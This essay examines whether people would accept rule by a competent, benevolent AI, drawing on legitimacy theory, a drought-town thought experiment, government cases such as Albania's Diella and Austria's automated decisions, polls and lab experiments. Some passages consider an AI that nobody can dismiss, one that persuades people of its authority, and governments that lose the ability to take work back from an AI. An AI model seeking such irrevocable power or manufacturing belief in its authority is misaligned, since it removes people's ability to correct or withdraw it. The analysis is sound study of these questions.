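# Would people accept benevolent rule by AI, and what makes imposed good outcomes legitimate?

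## The question, and what "legitimate" can mean

Under benevolent AI governance, an artificial intelligence would make binding public decisions for the good of the people it governs. No society is governed this way today. Plato's *Republic* describes a similar arrangement, in which philosophers rule the city because they know what is good for it. Both raise the question of whether knowing and wanting what is best for people entitles anyone to decide for them.

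Psychologists, political scientists and historians can study whether people would accept benevolent rule by AI, using surveys, experiments and the record of past reforms. Whether people would be right to refuse it is a separate question, for moral and political philosophy. The answers may well differ, since people's acceptance of a ruler doesn't always match the ruler's right to rule.

Most objections to AI in government concern its faults. An AI might misread the data, favour one group, serve the company that built it or pursue something nobody intended. These objections may be decisive against any real system, but they would lose their force if engineers fixed the faults. To find out whether anything else is wrong with rule by AI, we can assume that the AI is competent and benevolent. Competent means that its decisions leave people with greater welfare than human officials would have achieved.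 Welfare is how well people's lives go, whether measured by happiness, by satisfied preferences or by health and income. Benevolent means that its decisions aim at the good of the people it governs, whether or not it has feelings.

If a grown man's sister chose his job, his flat and his wife for him, and chose well, he would be better off. Most people would still think he had a complaint, and she could not answer it by pointing to how well her choices turned out. The problem may be that she never asked him, or that he has no way to make her stop, even if he never has reason to want to.

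The comparison with public decisions is imperfect. A person can choose a job without choosing anyone else's, but a town's residents cannot each choose the town's water supply. Some of them will have to live with a decision they opposed, whether it came from a fair vote or a machine. So a good objection to benevolent AI governance must not apply equally to majority voting. One possible objection is that the arrangement is imposed, meaning that someone puts it in force without the consent of the people it affects and gives them no way to refuse it. People who lose a vote have at least taken part in it, and can try again.

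### Four things that people run together

People use "legitimate" to mean several different things, and evidence about AI rule is easy to misread if these are confused. *Acceptance* is willingness to live with a decision, whether or not one likes it. *Compliance* is following a rule, whatever one thinks of it. *Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that an authority has the right to decide and that they ought to obey it. An authority has *normative legitimacy* if it actually has that right, whatever people believe. Philosophers disagree about what gives an authority this right, and some think good results can.

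Any of these can occur without the others. Suppose a town council bans wood stoves to clear the winter air. The council won its last election by fraud, so on most views it has no right to make the rule. Hardly anyone knows about the fraud for certain.

Anna thinks the councillors are crooks and is collecting signatures to overturn the ban, but she leaves her stove unlit because the inspectors hand out heavy fines. She complies without accepting the ban or seeing the council as legitimate. Ben is content for the ban to stay, though he doubts that the council has the right to make such rules, and he still lights his stove on cold nights. He accepts the ban without complying with it or believing in the council's authority. Carla believes that the council won fairly and that she ought to obey it. But her mother is ill and always cold, so Carla keeps the fire going and will not put up with the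 ban. She perceives the council as legitimate but neither accepts its decision nor complies with it.

If the count was instead honest and the rumour of fraud is false, then on most views the council has the right to make the rule. David, who believes the rumour, burns wood in protest and refuses to live with the ban. In his case, normative legitimacy is present but the other three are missing. A change in how officials counted the votes created that legitimacy, without anyone else in the town having to think or act differently.

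The four often go together in ordinary life, and someone who believes an authority is entitled to decide will usually obey it more readily. But this is an empirical regularity that has to be checked case by case. A questionnaire can record acceptance or perceived legitimacy, and an inspector can record compliance, but neither can record a right to rule. A very capable AI calls for further caution because it might be extremely good at persuasion. If it can bring people to believe in its authority, their belief is weak evidence that it has any. Hostility is also weak evidence that it lacks authority if the hostility comes only from a dislike of machines.

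### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists also sort the sources of legitimacy by where in the process of government they arise. Fritz Scharpf described two of them in *Governing in Europe* (1999), building on Abraham Lincoln's formula of government by the people and for the people. A decision has input legitimacy when it reflects what citizens want, as expressed through elections and other forms of participation. It has output legitimacy when it serves their common welfare by dealing effectively with problems they could not solve individually. Scharpf thought the European Union had too little input legitimacy, because Europeans lacked the common identity that makes a minority willing to lose a vote, and so its claim to govern had to rest largely on results.

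Vivien Schmidt added a third source, throughput legitimacy, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013). It comes from the quality of the daily work of governing between votes and policies, which the older scheme had not examined. That quality includes how efficient, transparent and accountable the work is, and how open it is to the people with something at stake. Schmidt argued that strong participation and good results can each make up for a lack of the other. She argued that a good process cannot make up for a lack of either, but a corrupt or secretive one can discredit both.

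A competent and benevolent AI has output legitimacy by assumption. It could also do well on throughput legitimacy by keeping a full record of its reasons, applying the same rules to everyone and reading every complaint, although the people it governs might still not understand it. It lacks input legitimacy unless people chose it and continue to steer it. This makes it an unusually clear test of how far good results can replace participation, and whether they can replace it entirely.

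The three terms alone do not settle that. Writers use them to describe both what leads people to believe in an authority and what makes it rightful, and good results might produce that belief without making the authority rightful. An AI that ended a famine could win enormous trust, but whether it had a right to govern would still be an open question.

### Three arrangements and a town in drought

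"Rule by AI" covers arrangements that differ in how much power people hand over. In the mildest, the AI advises on what would be best, and human officials make the binding decision and are free to ignore the advice. Strictly speaking, this falls short of benevolent AI governance because the AI binds nobody, but it is the natural baseline. In a stronger arrangement, the AI's decisions take effect without human approval, but the people it governs can dismiss it. In the strongest, the AI decides and nobody can dismiss it.

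The difference between a dismissible AI and an undismissible one is revocability, the real ability of the governed to withdraw or change the power they have handed over. A formal right to dismiss the AI may not be enough. For example, a town may have the right to dismiss the AI that runs its waterworks but be unable to do so because everyone who knew how to run them by hand has retired. An AI adviser can gain power in a similar way. If officials approve whatever it proposes because they cannot judge the proposals themselves, it is effectively making the decisions.

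Revocability is also different from consent. A town could vote unanimously to install an AI that no later vote can remove. The founders would have consented, but their children would live under an arrangement they had not chosen and could not refuse. An occupying army could install an AI without asking anyone, yet leave the inhabitants free to dismiss it the next morning. People may object to how an arrangement began or to their inability to end it.

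Suppose a town in a long drought has less water in its reservoir than people want to use. Households need to cook and wash, the hospital needs a steady supply, a laundry will lay off its staff if it has to close, and growers outside the town could lose orchards that took decades to mature. Each week someone has to set everybody's ration. An AI forecasts rain and demand, finds leaks, and sets rations that leave the townspeople as a whole better off than any plan the council would have made.

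If the AI only advises, it presents its plan and the councillors vote on it, with or without changes. If it decides but can be dismissed, it sets the rations and works the valves itself, and the residents can remove it by majority vote, after which the council takes over with its less effective plans. If nobody can dismiss it, the AI does the same work and no vote can change that.

Suppose the councillors adopt the AI's plan unchanged when it advises them, and the residents keep the AI when they could dismiss it. The residents then get the same water under all three arrangements. If they respond differently to the arrangements, or have a fair complaint under one but not another, the reason must be something other than the water.

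Suppose a grower loses her trees in every version. Where the AI advises, she knows which councillors voted for the plan and can campaign against them. Where the residents can dismiss the AI, she can ask her neighbours to do so, but she will probably fail because they get more from the AI than they would from the council. Where nobody can dismiss the AI, she can appeal only to the AI itself, which wishes her well and has already considered the loss of her trees.

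She may also disagree with it about more than her own loss. She could accept every forecast and still think the old orchards matter to the town in a way that adding up individual welfare leaves out. Skill at reaching good results does not settle this dispute about what the water is for, because the two sides disagree about which results are good.

### Public decisions that AI makes in 2026

Governments so far hand over much less than this to AI, though the amount is growing. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) reports that nearly all governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, have adopted AI in some form. It describes a shift from tools that answer questions and support decisions to systems that pursue goals with more autonomy.

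The United Arab Emirates plans to move half of its federal government's operations, services and tasks to AI agents within two years. The government set this target before it had worked out which tasks an autonomous agent may take on. More than 100 federal officials met in August 2026 to begin work on the strategy, including the frameworks that will determine those tasks, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA à base d'agents dans l'administration entre dans le dur* (2026).

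The best-known case is Albania's, though it involves much less rule by AI than its fame suggests. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, a virtual assistant, would become minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and works. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) records the accompanying promise that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". Rama remained answerable, however. The Tirana Times reported that the presidential decree appointing him also made him directly responsible for Diella.

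More than a year later, Diella does not award tenders. Despite its title, it is at most an adviser, and its main work has yet to begin. In July 2026 Rama's government expected to test an AI system for tenders in 2027 and perhaps use it from 2028, according to Gazeta Tema's *AI procurement system could be tested next year, PM says* (2026). In November Rama said that work on a new electronic procurement system would soon start. Diella is to oversee technical specifications, spending ceilings and the evaluation of bids, but people will still make the decisions, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information Agency. A second assistant, Gjoni, is to join it, Kokonozi (2026) reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. Rama has also promised that any interested party will be able to audit every step, according to the Media and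 Information Agency's *30th Anniversary of Public Procurement in Albania Marks Reflection on Achievements*.

Even so, opposition members banged on their desks when Rama presented Diella to parliament, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. Prosecutors have since accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group (IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, 2026). The suspect tenders do not include Diella's own development, and no one had been indicted in the case by August 2026. Still, Albanians who distrust Diella may mainly distrust the people who built it and run it. Assuming a benevolent AI removes that worry by definition, which no actual government can do.

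Austria has gone further with much less publicity. Until now, a human official has had to approve every *Bescheid*, a formal decision by a public authority in an individual case. On 23 September 2026 the lower house of parliament voted to let authorities issue these decisions fully automatically, using either fixed rules or AI (Cornelißen, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, 2026). The upper house approved the law on 8 October against the votes of the opposition parties (APA-OTS, *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026). The rules take effect once the government promulgates the law. They also let authorities grant benefits without an application, modelled on the existing automatic family allowance (APA-OTS, *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026).

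The state secretary for digitalisation gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples, but the law could reach further. Cornelißen noted that Germany permits fully automated decisions only where the official would have had no discretion, while Austria has no such limit. Ministries choose the eligible matters by regulation, without a separate act of parliament for each. The authority must test a system before using it, be able to halt a case and pass it to a person, and run continuing checks, though officials may examine only a sample of the decisions.

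Anyone who receives an automated decision can object within two weeks without giving a reason. The decision then lapses, and a human has to make a new one. This resembles the arrangement in which an AI decides but people can dismiss it, except that an objection removes the system only from the objector's own case. Only parliament or the responsible authorities can withdraw it altogether. The right to object does not cover automated penalty orders, for which people have only the legal remedies that existed before.

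## What people say in polls about a society run by AI

People who answer polls about benevolent AI governance can only imagine such an arrangement. The share who seem willing to let an AI decide for them is under 4% in one survey and 41% in another. Much of that gap comes from differences in the questions and in the people surveyed.

### Futures that are supposed to be good

In November 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success, whereas most polls about AI ask about its dangers. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68% want humans to make all major decisions and 67% view an AI-run future negatively. A smaller majority, 59%, reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human). Sixty-five percent oppose a world without work, and 20% welcome it.

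Teslo concluded that Americans are rejecting AI that has gone right. Two of the poll questions test that conclusion best because they come close to describing benevolent AI governance. One compared people's lives to those of well-cared-for pet dogs. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) describes this as a life free of material worries in which AI does nearly all the work and makes nearly all the decisions. Two thirds of respondents said no. About six in ten also rejected a benevolent superintelligence that prevents harm. The six-in-ten figure comes from Claude, the AI model that Koenfucius was interviewing, and may refer to the same question as the 59%.

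Both writers paraphrase the questions, and small differences in wording matter a great deal here. The pet question combines comfort and dependence with a comparison that many people would find insulting. Someone could be glad to have an AI run the waterworks and still object to being treated like a pet. Wanting humans to make all major decisions is also ambiguous, because a respondent may want this only because they expect the AI to make worse ones.

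Blue Rose had already drawn criticism for its wording. In March 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes technological innovation, published *Polling as Propaganda*, about an earlier Blue Rose poll on AI and the cost of living. ITIF objected that some questions forced a false choice. One made respondents choose between help for American workers, even at the cost of tech companies' profits, and incentives for those companies, even if they eliminated jobs. ITIF also complained that the firm led with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful and buried a near-even split on AI's future, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic. It noted that the poll's final slide was about which messages increase support for Democrats.

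Those complaints concern a different questionnaire, and ITIF has its own position to defend, but they are still a good reason to compare the November results with other firms' polls. Those polls found broadly similar views. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten American adults say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters in another October poll opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

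Blue Rose's finding that 58% would push a button to stop AI from advancing looks less reliable, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Results vary even on the simpler question of pace. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which the share who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%.

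### When the question grants that the AI is better

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, runs a series of international surveys called Global Dialogues. In one part of Round 9, the organisation asked 1,103 participants in 69 countries to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence.

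The survey also asked how people would most like community decisions to be handled. The most popular answer, at 49.7%, was for people to decide themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, but only 8.4% wanted a human to do so. When asked who should assist with decisions about local taxes and spending, 47.8% picked AI and 28.0% picked humans. Dislike of machines is therefore a poor explanation for the low support for letting AI decide.

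So participants seem to object to anyone deciding for them, human or machine, which makes their answers harder to use as evidence against AI rule in particular. Most people in democracies already put up with councillors and legislators deciding on their behalf, and participants who would most like to decide in person might put up with an AI too. The question measured which option people would choose from a list, not which options they would accept.

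At least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should make the decision because humans are affected by it and the AI is not. This reason would still apply however accurate the AI became. Taken literally, it would also disqualify judges, who don't serve the sentences they hand down, and few people think that should disqualify them. Perhaps participants meant that a judge lives under the same laws as the defendant and could be tried under them herself, whereas an AI could not.

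The Collective Intelligence Project has also published a figure of 58%, which looks much more favourable to AI rule, but its publications describe it inconsistently. *Democracy and AI* gives it as the share who agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives, while the *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives it as the share who trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The accompanying article, *How the World Lives with AI*, resolves the discrepancy by reporting both results: 58% for trust and 37% for better decisions. The article on round 9 likewise puts agreement that AI could make better decisions at 36.6%.

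These figures do not show that many people think AI would govern better and refuse it anyway. While 36.6% think AI could decide better and 65.8% would never let it make the rules, the overlap could be as small as 2.4%, even if the same people answered both questions. Nearly everyone who thinks AI could decide better might then be willing to let it make the rules. The organisation publishes its data, so if any round contained both questions, it would be easy to count how many of those who think AI could decide better also answered "never".

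### Young voters who would hand over power

The most favourable result comes from a poll of 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39. Rasmussen Reports conducted it in autumn 2025 with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. Of those polled, 41% supported giving an AI authority over most public policy, 49% opposed it and 10% were unsure.

Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the full question. The pollster first told respondents that significant advances in AI have led some people to suggest a more influential role for it in society, and that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of government officials, agencies and politicians. It then asked whether, if AI continues to improve, they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give an advanced AI system "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions". More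 respondents strongly opposed the proposal (34%) than strongly supported it (20%).

The sentence about unhappy Americans probably increased support for the proposal. It reminded respondents of what they disliked about the existing government just before they judged the alternative, and the question didn't mention AI's faults. The Washington Times (2025) left that sentence out when it quoted the question. It also described the AI as capable of running the government more efficiently, a claim that was not in the question.

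Respondents were nearly as willing to hand over other kinds of power. In questions with similar introductions, 36% supported letting an AI determine individuals' rights, including freedom of speech and religion, and 35% supported giving it control of the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war. One might expect far more resistance to an AI that decides people's rights than to one that sets policy, so the small difference suggests that some respondents were expressing a general mood and had not weighed each proposal separately.

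In Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute described young people as disillusioned, reasoning that institutions are already so broken that AI could hardly make things worse. If he is right, much of the 41% support reflects dissatisfaction with politicians and would fall if they did better, even if AI stayed the same.

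### Why the polls disagree

One person could sincerely give different answers to three polls about AI rule without contradicting herself. A 25-year-old who despises Congress, trusts her chatbot and wants ordinary people to vote directly on more laws might tell Rasmussen that she supports replacing lawmakers with AI, because lawmakers are the only alternative offered. In the Global Dialogues survey, she would instead choose to decide for herself with an AI's help, because that survey offers the option. She might also tell Blue Rose that humans should make all major decisions, because she takes "humans" to mean voters.

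Her case shows how much answers depend on what AI is compared with. A question that compares AI with politicians measures dislike of politicians as well as approval of AI. The wording also affects how much respondents commit to. "Never" rules out every future AI, however good and closely supervised. Supporting a proposal on the condition that AI keeps improving commits a person to much less, since she can imagine whatever improvement would satisfy her.

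Youth alone cannot explain both the Rasmussen and Global Dialogues results. Rasmussen polled nobody over 39, so its results cannot show that the young are keener on AI rule than the old. Its figures do suggest some difference by age among those it polled, since 40% of those aged 18 to 24 would hand over the militaries to AI, compared with 30% of those aged 35 to 39. But the Global Dialogues participants were also young, with 67% under 35, and two thirds of all participants would never let AI set the rules.

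Nationality may matter more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described a poll that GlobeScan conducted for The Economist in 34 countries in September 2026. Nearly nine in ten people in Nigeria and Vietnam said AI would improve their own lives, and AI was least popular in the United States and Europe. People can like AI without wanting it to govern. Still, an American poll is a poor guide to what people elsewhere would accept. The Global Dialogues sample doesn't represent them well either, because it consists of people with reliable internet access who signed up to a paid survey platform, and it leans urban and young.

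### Is acceptance rising or falling?

The best evidence of change over time comes from Switzerland. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to about 1,500 Swiss residents in early 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and to another 1,500 in the summer of 2023. Respondents said whether AI was acceptable in seven kinds of decision and how much control humans should keep, from humans deciding alone to AI deciding alone.

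Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven cases. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%. Differences by education, gender and language region also widened. The design cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change, because much else happened in those 17 months. But the fall in acceptance is evidence against the simple idea that people become more accepting of AI decisions as they become familiar with AI.

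The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports a more recent trend in the opposite direction. In each of three rounds between March and August 2025, slightly more people agreed that AI could make better decisions than their government representatives. Each round had only about 1,000 participants, so the rise may be due to chance, and the article presents the result under a heading about trust, which is the same confusion that affected the 58%. But both trends could be real, since people may come to think more highly of AI's judgement while becoming more reluctant to let it decide.

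### Do people refuse the arrangement or doubt the premise?

If a pollster asks whether you would like to live under a wise and kind superintelligence, you might say no because you want people to govern themselves, or because you don't believe it would be wise or kind, whatever the question says. The poll records the same answer either way, but only the first reason is an objection to AI rule that worked as promised.

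Most Americans doubt that AI is competent and benevolent, so disbelief in the premise could have produced the poll's results. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), only 22.3% agreed that generative AI systems can make the right decisions without human supervision, and 28.9% that they can operate in the public's best interest. YouGov (2026) found that 23% trust AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% are concerned that AI might threaten human survival. This is a serious problem for Teslo's reading of the poll. If respondents ignored the premise that the AI was benevolent and answered from these beliefs, Blue Rose would have found large majorities against AI rule even in a country where nobody valued self-government.

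The Global Dialogues question asks people to assume greater accuracy, but not good intentions. An AI could predict the effects of every law perfectly and use that skill to benefit the company that built it. Participants had reason to worry about this. In the 2025 index, 55% trust AI chatbots but only about 34% trust AI companies. OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that more than four in ten people think AI could help governments improve services or cut costs, but fewer trust governments to provide proper safeguards.

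Doubts about AI cannot explain why only 8.4% wanted a human to decide community matters for them, or why so many people endorsed a reason based on who is affected rather than on accuracy. These answers suggest that people value having a say, but a survey in which they lose nothing by refusing is a bad way to measure how much. Experiments that make people pay to keep control are better suited to that.

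### The experience machine and the pull of the familiar

People might also reject AI rule simply because it isn't what they have now. Philosophers have faced this difficulty with a thought experiment that resembles the pet question. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. If only how life feels from the inside mattered, you should plug in. Nozick expected people to refuse, and inferred that they care about other things too, such as actually doing what they seem to be doing.

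Most people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. When Dan Weijers put a version of the scenario to students for *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), 84% chose real life. But plugging in means leaving everything you know, and people tend to prefer what they already have. The refusals might reflect that preference and have little to do with wanting a life that is real.

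In *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the scenario. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along, by mistake, and could either stay or return to their real lives. If people valued reality above all, nearly everyone should have chosen to leave. When De Brigard said nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. When he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% stayed, and when he told them they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87% did.

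Weijers tried to remove any preference for the familiar by asking students what would be best for a stranger who had already spent about half of his life in the machine, so that neither choice was clearly the status quo. Just over half now favoured the machine. Some participants who had rejected the original offer gave reasons that the scenario ruled out, such as the machine breaking down. They doubted the premise, much as many Americans doubt that an AI would be benevolent.

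These were small groups of students, and the results do not show that people care only about pleasant experiences. About half of De Brigard's students would have given up the only life they remembered for one they knew nothing about, which is hard to explain unless reality mattered to at least some of them. But the 84% refusal rate clearly overstates how much reality mattered. The same could be true of the 59% or 68% in the Blue Rose poll.

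A pollster could reverse the question about AI rule in the same way. Suppose the residents of the town in drought learned that an AI had secretly set their water rations for twenty years, while the councillors only read out its figures. They can keep the AI or give the job to the council, which will do it less well. If most would keep the AI, much of the opposition in ordinary polls is probably attachment to the present arrangement. It would be much stronger evidence that residents value governing themselves if most chose the council and accepted less water. The poll would have to account for the secrecy separately, since people might reject the AI out of anger at being deceived.

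Attachment to the status quo may also be sensible. Someone who leaves a working democracy for an AI that nobody can dismiss cannot go back if the promises turn out to be false. She could reasonably demand much stronger evidence for that change than for one she could undo. A pollster would therefore have to ask about both an AI that people could dismiss and one that they could not.

The comparison with Nozick's machine also has limits. An AI that runs a town well delivers real water to houses, so the worry about living in an illusion does not apply. His point that people want to do things, and not merely have them happen, applies more directly. People also enter the machine alone and by choice, so even if every student in these studies had happily plugged in, that would not have shown that any of them would accept someone else plugging them in.

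## Experiments that swap a human decision-maker for an AI

Someone who tells a pollster that AI should not govern may dislike machines, expect bad decisions or resent having no say. Experiments can separate these reasons by changing one thing at a time.

In the simplest design, researchers keep a decision the same and change only who is said to have made it. Suppose every household in the drought town receives a letter cutting its water ration by a tenth. Half the letters, chosen at random, attribute the cut to a water official and the other half to an AI. Residents then rate how fair the cut is, how much they trust whoever made it and whether they accept it. Both groups face the same cut, so if one group gives clearly lower ratings, the difference comes from who they were told made the decision.

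One weakness of this fixed-outcome design is that the word "AI" also changes what people assume. Residents might rate the AI lower because they suppose that nobody can overrule it, or that it overlooked a sick child. The design also cannot show whether better results would make people more willing to accept the AI. To test that, researchers can keep the AI as the decider and vary the results, telling some residents that it leaves everyone with more water than the council's plan would, and others that it does no better. The most informative experiments vary the decider, the results and people's control over the decision together.

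### An algorithm for a boss

One experiment came close to the fixed-outcome design, using real work and real pay. In February 2023, researchers recruited American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and just over 1,500 completed the study. All the workers did the same work, but the researchers randomly assigned them to a job paying either $3 or $1. They told some workers that an algorithm had assigned their job and others that a staff member called Daniel or Danielle had.

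Workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the job than those with a human boss. But workers who lost the better-paid job made much the same complaints about both kinds of boss, and part of their grievance was being judged by a stranger. One wrote that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally", and another that Danielle, the human boss, "has no idea who I am".

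Several days later, the workers answered a survey that seemed to come from a different employer. It asked whether algorithms should replace human officials in decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and placing police patrols. Having an algorithmic boss made no detectable difference to their answers, whether it had given them the good job or the bad one, but what they had read during the job did. Workers who had read mostly favourable expert comments about AI were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who had read mostly unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. The comments had little effect on support for using algorithms in decisions about parole and other punishments, where support was lowest to begin with.

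### Choosing the algorithm and liking it less

People may prefer an AI before it decides and then like its decisions less than a human's. In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), participants, nearly all students, earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle, so their income depended on luck, effort and talent. They could then choose who would divide each pair's earnings, either a stranger with no stake in the result who was asked only to be fair, or an algorithm that imitated how several hundred survey respondents had divided such earnings.

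Participants chose the algorithm over a stranger about 64% of the time. To test whether they feared that the stranger would be biased, the researchers had everyone pick a favourite painting. In one version, they revealed these picks to everyone involved, because people sometimes favour those who share even a trivial taste. The share choosing the algorithm barely changed. Most participants chose it even when they shared the stranger's taste and could hope for a favour.

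The algorithm may have been popular because it reflected the pooled judgement of hundreds of people, while the stranger had only one person's idea of fairness. Deciding by pooled judgement is closer to a vote than to rule by a machine. Chugunova and Luhan doubt that the risk of relying on an individual explains the result, since participants' attitude to risk did not predict their choice, but people can prefer pooled judgement for reasons other than caution.

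After seeing the decisions, participants rated those made by humans about a quarter of a point higher on seven-point scales of fairness and satisfaction. The two deciders divided the money differently, so the researchers had to adjust for this statistically. In a second analysis, which added participants who had no choice of decider, the human advantage in fairness ratings fell to about an eighth of a point, which could be due to chance.

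Inconsistency mattered far more. Participants rated a decision about 1.4 points less fair when it followed no recognisable principle of fairness, whether a human or the algorithm made it. They did not mark a decision down for following a principle other than their own. The algorithm made inconsistent decisions more often than humans did (13% against 3%) because it handled each kind of token separately. A better algorithm could avoid that.

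Participants who could not choose the decider were about as satisfied as those who could. This is surprising if people mainly resent having a decider imposed on them. But the choice was narrow, since either decider would take full control of the money.

### Better results and the power to refuse

People can prefer an algorithm to a human when it performs well. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* describes an online survey of about 4,000 people, who imagined a decision about a coffee-shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. The researchers randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm as the starting decider, so attachment to the status quo could not favour humans overall. They then described the cost, speed and accuracy of both and asked whether the person wanted to switch. The law review article on the survey,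 *Worse Than Human?* (2022), reports that people preferred the algorithm in a range of these situations, and that cost, speed and accuracy strongly influenced their choices.

Those respondents could always switch. *The ABC of algorithmic aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2023) also tested decisions that people could not refuse. Its three experiments involved 1,192 people in Britain. Two were about investing the participant's money and one was about choosing a date. Each participant imagined one of eight situations, in which a human expert or an algorithm with the same data either gave advice the participant could ignore or made a decision the participant could not stop. The predicted result was good or poor (a return of 20% or 2%, or a match of 92% or 57%).

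| Change in the situation | Investing | Investing, repeated | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert instead of algorithm | no clear difference | no clear difference | +0.38 |
| Good result instead of poor | +0.64 | +0.49 | +1.14 |
| Power to refuse instead of none | +0.83 | +0.72 | +0.94 |

*Change in how far participants accepted the decision, on a seven-point scale (Schaap and colleagues).*

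An algorithm that gets good results and that nobody can refuse comes close to benevolent AI governance. On average, participants accepted it almost as much as a human expert who gets poor results and whose advice they can ignore. Average acceptance in the three experiments was 4.98 for the algorithm against 5.04 for the human, 4.59 against 4.76, and 4.43 against 4.44. These figures are rough because only about 50 people imagined each situation, and nobody saw both options side by side. In the investing experiments, a return ten times as high was only about enough to make up for losing the power to refuse.

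The researchers also asked participants whether they would use such a decider in real life. One result suggests that dislike of algorithms depends on control. In the repeated investing experiment, participants were clearly less willing to use the algorithm than the human when they could not refuse the decision, but about equally willing when they could. This was the only one of 18 such interactions that was statistically significant, so it could easily be a fluke.

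All of these decisions were private. In a public decision such as the drought town's rationing, no government, human or AI, could give everyone the power to refuse.

### Faster refunds and a weaker sense of control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked 1,198 people in Britain to imagine how their country processes tax returns, approves welfare claims and decides on bail. For each task, participants read one of five descriptions, chosen at random. In the first, people do the work slowly and with some mistakes or inconsistency. In the second, an AI does much of the work faster or more consistently. The other three repeat the second description and add a drawback.

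The drawbacks come from principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) that it cannot fully supervise. *Assessability* is whether the principal can understand how the agent decides. In the tax example, the manufacturer keeps the AI's criteria secret, and even the tax office is unsure what they are. *Dependency* concerns whether the principal can take the task back. Here the tax office has laid off many of its auditors, and the rest can hardly check or correct the AI. *Contestability* is whether anyone can challenge a decision. The AI handles the first objection itself, and a taxpayer has to sue to get a human review.

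Trust in government averaged 3.21 out of 7 when people did the work and 3.71 when the AI did it well, but participants' sense of losing control also rose, from 4.14 to 4.50. Reading about any of the drawbacks lowered trust to about 2.7, below its level under human officials, and raised the sense of lost control to about 5.4. About two thirds of these participants, or slightly more, wanted the government to use less AI.

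Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". A government gives an AI more work because the AI does it well. Experienced staff leave, officials stop understanding the decisions, and complaints go through the same system that caused them. By the time people notice what they have lost, the government can no longer easily take the work back. Officials would probably drop a bad system long before then. A competent and benevolent AI is therefore especially likely to cause this failure, since nobody sees much need to maintain the old skills.

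The experiment tests only part of this argument. It shows how people react to a description of the end of the process, but it didn't follow a government or its citizens over time. People might turn against a successful AI as they learn what depends on it, or they might get used to it.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of using AI from the effect of its results. The human officials are slow and the AI is fast, so the extra trust may be a response to speed. The drawbacks combine lost control with bad results, such as errors nobody can correct and suspicions that the AI favours the rich. The wording may also have influenced the answers. The tax example about contestability mentions an "anonymous machine", and participants were then asked whether "anonymous forces" make decisions that affect their lives.

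Most importantly, no description included human officials who were as secretive, irreplaceable or hard to challenge as the AI. Many people would feel they had lost control to such officials too, so the large effects of these drawbacks may have little to do with machines.

Participants also felt a loss of control under the AI without drawbacks. This loss was smaller, but it is harder to explain away because their trust rose at the same time. Wuttke and colleagues call it robust across all three tasks, though for welfare it was only 0.23 points and could be due to chance. It was largest for bail, at 0.43 points, where the AI only provides an initial risk score. If people feel a loss of control even when an AI only advises, keeping a human formally in charge may not fully reassure them.

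### From running services to making laws

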